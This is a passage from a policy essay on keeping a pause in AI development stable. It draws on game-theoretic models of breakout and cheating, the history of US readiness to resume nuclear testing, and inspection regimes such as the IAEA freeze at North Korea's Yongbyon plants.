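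He considered wars fought to prevent a shift in power more important. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. B has a 50% chance of winning a war today but only 20% from next year on. Each side loses 1 by fighting. If B fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus the 1 lost by fighting, which is 4. If it waits, A can give it everything this year, but from next year A will be strong enough to leave it only 0.1 a year, so waiting is worth at most 1.9. A would promise B a larger share later, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise, so B attacks. Neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other in this example, and better communication would not help.

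A pause with a planned end sets a date for a shift in power. If one country has kept more chips and engineers ready, it will pull ahead after the restart, and it can't credibly promise now not to use that lead. Its rival then has a reason to break the agreement by restarting early, and might even have a reason to attack. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it. As a partial remedy, Fearon suggested that a rising state can give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack, as the European powers once did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. Parties to a pause could similarly try to keep their abilities to restart roughly equal.

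### Inspections that reassure one side and endanger the other

A party that could see every violation immediately wouldn't need to trust anyone, but inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is why states seldom agree to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

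After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Even perfect proof that the work had stopped would have left a reason to worry, because Iraq had kept the experts it needed to restart the programmes and planned to do so once sanctions ended.

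Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The superpowers accepted inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty only when they came to see the risk from inspections as mild.

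An AI pause is a mixed case by these standards. Coe and Vaynman expect more trouble when the forbidden activity resembles permitted ones and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both are true of a data centre, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers, and an inspector with enough access to tell the difference may also be able to copy a model's weights. But the largest data centres are few and hard to hide, and private companies own most of those in the West. Governments, however, have more to lose from limits on AI than from limits on warships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to curb a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses.

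Inspecting readiness to resume is even more sensitive. To prove that it could restart in three months, a government would have to show a rival where its idle chips are, which engineers matter most and how far its preparations have gone. The rival could use this information to sabotage the effort or recruit the engineers.

### When does cheating pay?

Coe and Vaynman express the temptation to cheat as an inequality. A state pays k to arm in secret, and the attempt succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. An agreement can hold if

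δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλD − k

S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the other side can offer as a reward for complying. D is what a cheat would win with the new weapons compared with the punishment for cheating, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss of reward, and the right side is its expected gain. Better detection makes an agreement easier, and faster arming makes it harder.

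A simpler version shows why restart times matter. A party gains G from a violation that nobody catches in time, and loses L if the others do catch it in time. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth (1 − q)G − qL on average. It therefore doesn't pay when

q ≥ G/(G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 5, the threshold is 0.67. Whether q reaches it depends partly on the breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden result. Diplomats have also used breakout time to measure the danger from Iran's nuclear programme. If monitors have a 15% chance of noticing a violation each month, their chance of noticing it within n months is 1 − 0.85ⁿ.

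| Breakout time | L | Chance of detection (q) | Threshold | Average value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | −2.9 |
| 6 months | 5 | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.7 |
| 6 months | 10 | 0.62 | 0.50 | −2.5 |
| 3 months | 10 | 0.39 | 0.50 | +2.3 |

With a breakout time of 12 months, cheating isn't worth the risk. If the party keeps its chips and staff ready enough to break out in six months, cheating becomes worthwhile, even though monitoring is no worse than before. But if the other side is also ready to restart, it can do more damage to a cheat's plans. If this raises L to 10, the threshold falls to 0.5 and cheating is deterred again. A party's readiness therefore threatens others by shortening its breakout time, but it also protects that party by increasing what others would lose by cheating. If both sides cut their breakout times to three months, however, cheating becomes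 worthwhile again even with the higher L.

These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured G or L for an AI pause, and the real situation could be worse for several reasons. The other parties' response window is the time they have to detect a violation and respond before it gives a decisive advantage. If a response takes three months and the breakout takes six, detection helps only in the first three months, and q falls from 0.62 to 0.39. The formula also assumes that each month brings an independent chance of detection. If the monitors don't know that a hidden site exists, another six months may help them very little.

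L also depends on whether anyone will respond to a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a cheat expects a response only half the time, an L of 10 deters no better than a certain L of 5. An AI pause adds a difficulty that Schelling described for threats in general. A government that paused because it thinks AI development is dangerous would have to respond to a violation by resuming that development, and a rival may doubt that it would.

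Coe and Vaynman reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, if inspections expose no secrets that help an attacker, an agreement is always possible, even when one side can arm quickly and the other responds slowly. With good enough monitoring, the slow side sees a violation immediately and is no worse off than if it had never signed. That may not hold for an AI pause, because a country whose engineers disperse and whose data centres decay while it complies will respond more slowly than it would have without the agreement. A commitment to pause therefore depends on a commitment to stay ready to resume, at least for any country that doubts its rival.

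Ideally, a party could restart quickly in the open but not in secret. Idle chips under an inspector's seal would come close, because their owner could switch them on within days, but only by breaking the seal.

### Deterring with weapons that don't exist

A much older version of this argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that states dismantle all their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books that year summarised the idea: nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to build the bomb, so the prospect of rearmament could deter an attack much as the weapons do now. On this view, if states needed about a month to rearm, the world would be safer from accidents and moments of passion.

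Schell also wanted defences against nuclear attack. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* describes his sequence as a freeze, then an agreement to abolish the weapons, then strategic defences. In the inequality, defences would lower G, because a few hidden bombs would be worth less to a cheat. The threat to rebuild would raise L.

In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Christopher Ford (2010) credits Schell's book with bringing the idea into the modern disarmament debate. Ford's shorter essay, *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The idea has several names, including weaponless deterrence and "virtual nuclear arsenals", the title of an article by Mazarr (1995). Part of its attraction is that it doesn't require states to become trusting.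 *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2016) notes that it appeals to the same "self-help" reasoning as realism, the school of thought in which states must look after their own security.

Solly Zuckerman, a British scientist who had advised his government on defence, replied to the 1984 letter that no country could rearm in about a month after getting rid of all its weapons. McFarlane (1984), in *The Abolition*, a review for a Canadian peace paper, was instead disappointed that the plan still rested on deterrence.

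Schelling, who had written about deterrence under total disarmament as early as 1962, raised the most serious objection in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He started by asking what it means to have a weapon. He had once written that Switzerland did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. What matters about a disarmed nuclear power is therefore the schedule of how many weapons it could produce and by when. A paused AI developer has a similar schedule, which starts with its restart time.

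Schelling then imagined a crisis in which every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild, so all of them would race. The winner could use its first few bombs on its rivals' laboratories and stores of material, or demand that they surrender or stop rearming. Knowing this, governments would keep rebuilding plans ready for immediate use, practise them, and hold lists of foreign facilities to destroy. He called it "a nervous world" in which every crisis would be a nuclear crisis. He thought the world was safer with the existing arsenals, which decades of work had made hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

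Ford also became less optimistic about deterrence through rebuilding as he studied it, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Could Virtual Deterrence Actually Increase the Chances of Nuclear War?* draws on his work to warn that keeping only the know-how and the factories might make nuclear war more likely.

Schelling's argument has two weak points. First, he assumed that the first few weapons would be decisive. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, objected that Schelling credited nuclear weapons with seemingly limitless power. A country with three bombs might well hesitate against a large, dispersed enemy. Second, Schelling compared a disarmed world in crisis with a calm armed one. Schell, in *The Power of Abolition*, insisted that the dangers of abolition be weighed against the danger that more and more states acquire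 the bomb. But he conceded that if a great power such as Russia broke an abolition agreement, the others could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

No group of rival nuclear powers has ever disarmed this far, so history can't settle the dispute. Fearon's model suggests that the race Schelling feared is most dangerous when a short lead gives a large advantage and a few strikes could destroy the other side's means of rebuilding. Schell's scheme therefore looks much better if the facilities are dispersed and protected and a lead of a few weeks brings little advantage.

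AI differs from nuclear weapons in both respects. Copies of the weights and training code can sit in many places, so a rival would struggle to destroy them all, though the large data centres needed for training are easier to find and attack. The value of a short lead is the bigger worry. A state that rearms second can still deter the first with a small arsenal if it survives long enough to build one, but a developer that restarts second may never catch up if the leader is already using its models to speed up its research. Schelling's objection is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons if AI can speed up research in this way, an assumption that people who doubt self-improving AI reject.

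Schelling suggested one way out of the race, though he thought it only "might, just might" work. The parties could negotiate a crash "rearmament agreement", under which they would all build small arsenals while the disarmament inspectors stayed in place. The AI equivalent would be a joint restart at an agreed pace, with inspectors still in the data centres. The parties could agree on those terms before they pause, when none of them is in a hurry yet.

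## Has the United States stayed ready to resume nuclear testing?

No state has yet tried to rely on being able to rebuild nuclear weapons it gave up. But since 1963 the United States has promised to stay able to resume kinds of nuclear testing it has stopped, which is probably the longest-running promise of its kind. Governments test nuclear weapons by exploding them to find out whether a new design works, whether an old one still does, or what the explosion does to other equipment. The United States carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. Its official restart time is two to three years, but it has never had to prove that it could restart that quickly.

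### The surprise of 1961

The first moratorium began in late 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing. It rested on declarations, with no treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. According to Steeves (2020), in *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, it carried out 57 tests before the year ended, including the 55-megaton Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were almost certainly preparing during the moratorium.

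The United States set off a small underground explosion two weeks later but took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric testing, with a large series that began in April 1962. Steeves, an Air Force officer who studied test readiness as a fellow at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, writes that the country had great difficulty producing a timely and equivalent response.

American weapons scientists had still done some experiments during the moratorium. Four types of weapon that entered service in 1958 had a design flaw that might have let an accident set off a nuclear explosion, and scientists could not determine by calculation how serious it was. President Eisenhower's administration let Los Alamos investigate with hydronuclear tests, whose nuclear yield is typically smaller than the energy of the conventional explosives that start them. The laboratory answered the most urgent questions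 within four months. The administration considered these tests compatible with its moratorium, whereas the US government today accepts only "zero yield" and does not conduct them. The moratorium had no treaty text and no inspectors, so each government decided for itself what its halt covered.

### The safeguards of 1963

In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to monitor them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, feared that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and that the country would let down its guard. According to Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, they supported it on four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

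- **Safeguard A:** an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
- **Safeguard B:** modern laboratories that would attract and keep scientists
- **Safeguard C:** the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- **Safeguard D:** better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

Senators wanted to be sure that the government would carry these out. The leaders of both parties in the Senate met President Kennedy, who then gave them "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter. This helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and Medalia thinks Dirksen's support swayed the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Treaties need a two-thirds majority, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had voted against it.

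Under the bargain, the United States gave up one kind of testing but promised to pursue another aggressively. Safeguard A also did much to keep the country ready. As long as engineers were exploding weapons underground, most of the people and skills needed for a test stayed in use.

Safeguard C, the 1963 promise to stay ready to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, weakened over time. At the time, nobody knew how much scientists could learn from underground tests. They learned a great deal, so atmospheric tests mattered less, but staying ready to resume them remained expensive. In January 1976 President Ford dropped the word "promptly" from the promise and committed only to a "basic capability". In 1993 Congress banned all spending on it. The Soviet Union had no say in these changes because the safeguards were promises American officials had made to one another.

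### Renewing the promise after 1992

The last US test took place on 23 September 1992. Nine days later, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted testing for nine months. The law also banned underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested later. By the law's wording, the ban therefore ended in 1998. The foreign tests gave presidents little reason to resume testing, and none has done so.

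President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993. China tested a weapon that October, and in November Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 15, which required the Energy Department to maintain the ability to carry out a nuclear test within two to three years. Such a directive stays in force under later presidents unless one of them replaces it.

In 1995 Clinton announced six new safeguards to accompany the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. They again included a basic capability to resume testing, and the Joint Chiefs again supported the treaty on the understanding that the safeguards came with it. When the Senate debated the treaty in 1999, Joe Biden, then a senator, pointed out that Clinton's statement could not bind future presidents. The Senate could bind them by making the safeguards conditions of its approval. It accepted those conditions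 unanimously but then rejected the treaty 51 to 48, so the binding version of the safeguards never took effect.

Steeves argues that an earlier set of safeguards, which the Senate attached to two treaties in 1990, is still legally binding. But the Senate's declaration called for safeguards "consistent with national interests and resources", and a government that wants to save money can use that wording to justify weaker ones.

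### What it takes to carry out one test

An underground test starts with a shaft or tunnel deep enough to contain the explosion. Workers mount the weapon and its instruments on a rack or in a canister, and a large crane lowers them into the shaft. Workers then plug the shaft with expanding grout and epoxy to keep radioactive gas from escaping. Cables carry the measurements to the surface in fractions of a microsecond, before the explosion destroys the instruments. After the explosion, workers drill back down to collect samples for chemists. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, divides the work into at least 15 specialties.

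Steeves took an informal inventory in 2020, relying heavily on interviews with current and retired Los Alamos staff. The Nevada test site had 33 drilled holes, usable if still open and stable. Much of the equipment was in poor condition. The large crane had gone for salvage, and the wire ropes and pipes needed strength tests. Engineers had built the leftover racks for particular tests and could not simply reuse them for another. The special cables that stop gas from leaking along them had lain in the desert for almost 30 years, and no company still made them. Someone would also have to start making the grout and epoxy again.

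The Nevada test site has become harder to use. Greater Las Vegas had 25,000 inhabitants in 1951, 700,000 at the time of the last test and 2.7 million by 2020, many of them near tall buildings that an underground explosion could shake. Steeves thinks that any test in southern Nevada other than a very small one is highly unlikely, and he considers the alternatives no better. Amchitka Island in Alaska is remote and hosted tests until 1971, but its infrastructure has decayed and it lies in a wildlife refuge. Steeves may be too pessimistic, because a president who had decided to test might well accept local anger. But the growth of Las Vegas by two million people during the moratorium has not affected the official restart time.

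Readiness also depends on legal clearance. Rules protecting workers, the public and the environment have expanded considerably since 1992, and engineers would have to show that a test complied with them. A 2012 National Academies of Sciences study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, concluded that the restart time depends more on these rules than on equipment or technical requirements. A president can declare a national emergency and waive the rules.

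If the Academies are right, the country could test much sooner in an emergency than in normal times. If Steeves is right about the equipment, a waiver would help less, because engineers would still need items such as cables. Some of the rules also guard against danger. In 1970, an underground test in Nevada called Baneberry leaked radioactive gas, partly because of the surrounding geology. Gas could still escape from a test if a waiver let engineers skip the containment paperwork.

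### The official restart times

The government has given several timelines for resuming nuclear testing, and its critics have proposed others. In *Responsive Infrastructure*, Scheber (2025) calls for the ability to test within two years. He also quotes the Foster Panel, which told Congress in 2002 that taking two to three years to prepare a test was too slow to give a president a useful option.

| Date | Source | Restart time | Kind of test |
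|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | President Clinton's directive | 2–3 years | Not specified |
| 2002 | Foster Panel (proposal) | 3–12 months | Depends on the type |
| 2003 | Senate defence bill for fiscal 2004 | 18 months | Not specified |
| 2017 | Energy Department plan for fiscal 2018 | 6–10 months | Simple |
| 2017 | Energy Department plan for fiscal 2018 | 24–36 months | Fully instrumented |
| 2022 | President Biden's memorandum | 36 months | Existing weapon, limited instruments |
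| 2025 | Scheber (proposal) | 2 years | Fully instrumented |

An estimate of how long the United States would need to resume testing is of little use unless it specifies the kind of test. A simple test to show the world that the country is willing to explode a weapon requires an existing weapon, a hole and few instruments. For a fully instrumented test, scientists must first design and build the instruments that will help them learn why the weapon performed as it did, and testing a new design is harder still.

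On this reading, the promise has weakened even though the time allowed has hardly changed. Clinton's directive and Biden's memorandum both allow up to three years, but Biden's covers only a test of a weapon from the existing stockpile with limited instruments. The Energy Department had expected to manage a fairly similar simple test in 6 to 10 months. That estimate depended on the government waiving some rules, but this doesn't obviously explain the gap, because Biden's timeline also depends on the government overcoming legal barriers. Scheber finds it odd that NNSA expects to test only in something like a national emergency yet allows itself 36 months to respond.

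Steeves concluded that resuming testing even within two to three years would be a significant challenge. John Hopkins, who once directed nuclear testing at Los Alamos, went further in 2017, arguing that most of the equipment was obsolete, sold or badly maintained, that the knowledge was "all but gone", and that the country would have to reinvent testing instead of resuming it. Both accounts come from people who want better readiness or from the retired testers they admire. Neither these accounts nor the official figures are based on a timed trial.

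To check whether the country was ready to test, Barry Hannah, a senior official in the Navy's missile programme, proposed that crews prepare a shaft every year, lower a dummy device and its instruments into it, and seal it. This would maintain skills and reveal what was missing. It would also come close to measuring how long a restart would take. Rehearsing the restart of a large training run would do the same for AI, though a rehearsal that used too much compute would itself break the pause.

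### Money and staff

NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal 2010. It pays for related activities through other programmes, chiefly its research on the existing stockpile. It requested $4.2 billion for that research for fiscal 2026 and wants $4.6 billion for fiscal 2027, the latter according to *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026). Part of the 2027 money would pay for two new facilities for underground experiments in Nevada. The amount the country spends on being able to test cannot be determined from these figures.

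NNSA's stated strategy is to "reconstitute" testing when it needs to, "rather than maintaining obsolete facilities and capabilities". This is defensible, because old cables and cranes cost money to keep and a modern test would probably use modern instruments anyway. But readiness now means that the agency promises to rebuild the ability to test within three years, rather than preserving it.

Whether the government has honoured the safeguards has long been disputed. Supporters of the test ban could point out that Congress spent $68.9 billion on maintaining the weapons between fiscal 1996 and 2008, slightly more than presidents had requested. But a congressional commission found in 2009 that funding for the safeguards had been inadequate. Medalia traces the disagreement to the safeguards, which never specified how to measure success. He considered using a guaranteed level of funding, but recognised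 that funding measures only what goes into a programme. He also noted that some people regard "elastic" standards as no standards at all.

At its peak, nuclear testing employed about 4,000 people at Los Alamos and 7,000 at the Nevada site. Only a fraction of that number still work on tests, none of which are nuclear explosions. A scientist who was 30 at the last nuclear test is now 64. Wendee Brunish, who led the Los Alamos group that worked on containing explosions, told Steeves that expertise in designing and evaluating containment would soon be "almost non-existent". Retired scientists have guided younger ones through field exercises in Nevada, and Los Alamos has been digitising more than 10 million documents, although documents don't record tacit knowledge.

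Scheber's most practical proposal for the first months of a restart is that Congress put money into an "escrow" account, which the laboratories could use as soon as doubts about a weapon led them to seek the president's approval for a test. A test cost around $100 million in 1992, when all the equipment was in working order, and nobody has a credible estimate for today. Without a separate fund, a laboratory might have to cut other research to pay for a test. Scheber suspects that the fear of losing money has biased the laboratory directors' annual reports on whether they need to test. He quotes a former director who called testing a "poor bargain" if it meant giving up advanced computing or all laboratory experiments.

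An escrow account would remove that reason for not asking. It would also let preparations start as soon as a problem appeared, but it wouldn't keep anyone in practice, because nobody could spend the money before then. Scheber separately recommends surveying the country's test readiness and immediately correcting any gaps.

### Did substitute work preserve the skill?

In 1993 Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the weapons and the expertise behind them without nuclear explosions. Laboratories take old weapons apart to look for signs of ageing. They photograph imploding metal with powerful X-ray machines, recreate extreme temperatures with lasers, and simulate explosions on some of the world's fastest computers. They also carry out subcritical experiments in Nevada, using conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

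This programme has been very successful at establishing whether the weapons work. By 2020 the directors of the three laboratories had each signed 24 annual assessments without asking for a nuclear test. Joseph Martz, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, told Steeves that testing had been "the world's biggest shortcut", because people who could explode a weapon didn't need to understand it in detail. He said that without tests they had to study it properly. But Scheber quotes an experienced designer who warned that simulation codes "always lie", and he thinks the laboratories rely on them too heavily.

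The United States has been less successful at preserving the skills needed for testing. Subcritical experiments train the people who design instruments and set them up underground, and an official cost study in 2002 described them as the main way to train new measurement specialists. But these experiments produce no nuclear yield, so crews don't have to contain an explosion, and they don't require crews to combine all 15 specialties in one operation. A scientist at Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, compared the problem to an athlete who exercises a fifth of his skills and expects to perform fully on game day.

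Subcritical experiments are also infrequent. The United States began them in July 1997 and had carried out 34 by May 2024, little more than one a year. The Nevada site hosted 928 nuclear tests in about four decades, or more than 20 a year. NNSA plans to reach three subcritical experiments a year by 2030.

In 1997 Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, wrote that subcritical experiments exercised most of the key skills needed for readiness. Twenty years later Hopkins said that the knowledge had almost disappeared. They may both have been right, because Hecker was writing only five years after the last test, when many experienced people were still at work and could supply the skills that the experiments did not exercise.

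Stewardship therefore did more to replace testing than to preserve the ability to test. Its success also weakened the case for funding that ability, just as successful underground tests had weakened the case for Safeguard C. Similarly, if researchers learned during an AI pause to make existing models safer and more useful without large training runs, governments would have less reason to fund the ability to resume those runs.

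The United States has kept its promises unevenly. It has maintained its moratorium, the laboratories, the test site, the test holes and part of the workforce, and it has continued to work on detecting foreign tests. But the two-to-three-year restart time has been more a stated target than a real capability, at least for a fully instrumented test. The country could probably explode an existing weapon underground within that time if a president cleared the legal obstacles and accepted more risk, but nobody outside the government can confirm even this.

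### President Trump's order

On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting President Xi Jinping of China, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile test flights. Later statements by the vice-president and the secretary of war did not settle the question.

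The phrase "on an equal basis" is also hard to apply because the US government says that Russia and China have secretly carried out nuclear tests, which both deny. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that Chinese tests had yields of hundreds of tons, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Some experts dispute the accusations. DiNanno said the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out full underground explosions.

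The officials who would carry out the order showed little enthusiasm for it. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing — energy secretary* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate in May that there was still no technical need for explosive tests, though the president might have other reasons. TASS added that Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, opposed resuming them. Williams had testified in April that his agency would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. That work will compete with test readiness for money and people.

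The most relevant activity in Nevada since then was an experiment on 30 September 2026, when NNSA set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Crews had opened a very large cavity about 300 metres down and lowered a large explosive device into it, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. A cavity muffles seismic waves, so a country might use one to hide a nuclear test. The experiment served Safeguard D, but it also gave crews practice in some of the steps that Hannah wanted them to rehearse. A suspicious foreign observer could have seen it as preparation for a nuclear test.

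In November 2026 Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). By early December, 13 months after Trump's announcement, the United States had not carried out an explosive test or said clearly whether it would.

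The official clock starts when the president decides to test, and officials disagree about whether Trump has done so. If the announcement counted as that decision, a test would be due between October 2027 and October 2028. An AI agreement that includes a restart time would need to specify which act starts the clock. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a country had missed its deadline or was still deciding whether to restart.

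### Does readiness invite testing?

When a government can test quickly, some officials will want to use that option in disputes with other countries. In 2020 members of Trump's first administration discussed a test, and some advocates thought it could help in negotiations with Russia and China. A former official has called for "immediate test readiness" to give the president maximum flexibility. Preparations can also alarm rivals. Vladimir Yermakov, a senior Russian arms control official, has told TASS that indirect signs suggest Washington may be getting ready for full-scale tests, and Putin has said that Russia would respond in kind.

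People who defend readiness can cite the 1963 treaty, which the Joint Chiefs would not support without the safeguards. Kennedy's assurances also helped win Dirksen's vote. The treaty might have passed anyway, but Kennedy evidently did not want to take the risk. The safeguards had less effect in 1999, when the Senate voted on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Chiefs supported the treaty and no senator objected to the safeguards, but most senators still voted against it, partly because they doubted that anyone could verify compliance. A promise of readiness can reassure people who fear being caught unprepared, but it doesn't address the worry that the other side will cheat undetected.

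The history of Safeguard C is the best evidence against the idea that readiness leads to testing. From 1963 to 1976 the United States was under orders to be able to resume atmospheric tests promptly, but it never resumed them. Since 1992 its readiness has been too weak to provide much evidence either way. A long restart time may even have protected the moratorium after October 2025, because no one could carry out the order to resume testing before its opponents had a chance to argue against it.

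The moratorium has probably survived for the simpler reason that the United States benefits from it. Steeves counts 1,054 American tests and 715 Soviet ones, and Hecker argued in November 2025 that the United States also has much better computer models. If it resumed testing, Russia and China could do the same and catch up. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that other specialists agreed. A country that leads when a halt begins has less reason to end it or to spend money on staying ready to resume. The leader in an AI pause might neglect its readiness for the same reason, while a country that was behind would have more to gain from restarting early.

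## How do inspectors check a halt that could be reversed?

No foreign inspector has had to judge whether the United States could resume nuclear testing, but other governments have halted weapons work under inspection, sometimes for years, while keeping some means to restart it. Three cases are well documented: North Korea's plutonium plants at Yongbyon, Iran's uranium enrichment, and the factories that once made chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected the nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected the factories.

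### The inspectors' tools

An inspection usually begins with a declaration, in which the owner lists its sites, equipment and materials. Under OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the declaration covers each factory's location, production history, capacity, site plan and spare parts. It also describes the normal pattern of safety and security work at the idle site, which helps inspectors recognise unusual activity later.

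Inspectors then check the list at the site and record a baseline. They attach seals to doors, valves and machines. Opening a seal leaves a trace, but a seal can't stop anyone from using a machine. Inspectors also use cameras to monitor the surrounding areas. Those who live near the site can check the seals often and visit unsealed areas at short notice. At Yongbyon, the notice was 20 minutes to an hour, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

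In material accounting, inspectors measure how much nuclear material a state has and track every later change. If the measurements don't match the state's records, the state may have hidden or diverted some material.

All these measures reveal a restart but don't slow it much. To slow it, the owner can take machines out of the plant and store them under the inspectors' watch. Disabling the plant goes further, because workers cut pipes or remove parts so that a restart requires repairs. The owner can also convert the plant, by destroying the specialised equipment and using the rest for something permitted, or destroy it entirely so that nothing is left to restart.

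| Measure | How long a restart then takes | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, material accounting | No extra time | A working plant, within agreed limits |
| Seals, cameras, resident inspectors | About 11 weeks at Yongbyon | Intact but idle equipment |
| Monitored storage | Probably weeks to months | Intact machines, and whatever part of the plant still runs |
| Disabling | An estimated 6–18 months at Yongbyon | Idle equipment in need of repair |
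| Conversion | Probably a year or more | A working civilian plant |
| Destruction | Probably years | The site, at most |

A longer restart time usually requires the owner to give up more capacity, but conversion is an exception. A converted factory earns money, unlike a sealed one, and would take much longer to restart. Switching an AI data centre to serving customers wouldn't add the same delay, because all its specialised equipment would stay in place.

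### The Yongbyon freeze

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze five facilities: a small reactor that produced plutonium in its fuel, the plant that made the fuel, a reprocessing plant that extracted the plutonium, and two larger reactors still under construction. In return it was to receive two reactors less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were ready.

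IAEA inspectors arrived a month later and stayed for eight years. They relied mainly on seals, which they checked frequently, but also used cameras and short-notice visits. They photographed the unfinished reactors and compared the photographs with new ones a few times a year. The IAEA was confident that operations and construction had stopped.

North Korea also negotiated the right to keep its reprocessing plant ready to restart. The plant contained mixer-settlers, machines that separate plutonium from uranium and waste. GAO reports that North Korea told the IAEA these machines needed frequent maintenance so that they would still work if the agreement collapsed. The IAEA therefore left them unsealed and let operators run them briefly each month while inspectors watched. It could not be sure the machines stayed off at other times, so it arranged to install sensors that would detect the motors'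 vibrations and magnetic signals. This is a rare example of inspectors supervising a country's readiness to restart. An AI pause could allow practice runs on similar terms, with a fixed limit on the runs and a meter to measure them.

Inspectors could not settle other questions. North Korea refused to let them install instruments on the tanks of liquid nuclear waste, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had made before the freeze. It said it had produced only half the graphite blocks for one of the unfinished reactors, although that reactor had been due for completion in 1995, and inspectors could not rule out a hidden stock. In May 1994, before the freeze, operators had unloaded the small reactor without setting aside the fuel rods that the IAEA wanted to measure. Some of the radioactive traces in those rods decayed over the following years. An inspector who arrives after a halt begins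 may be able to confirm that it is real without ever learning what the owner had already accumulated.

### How the seals came off

In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries in November. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove the seals and cameras.

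The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed. On 21 December North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut those on the pond that held some 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December they had opened the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. They told the inspectors that the reactor would run again within one to two months. On 27 December the government ordered the inspectors out, and the last two were due to leave on 31 December. A senior IAEA official recalled that the inspectors saw the agency's surveillance equipment being turned off.

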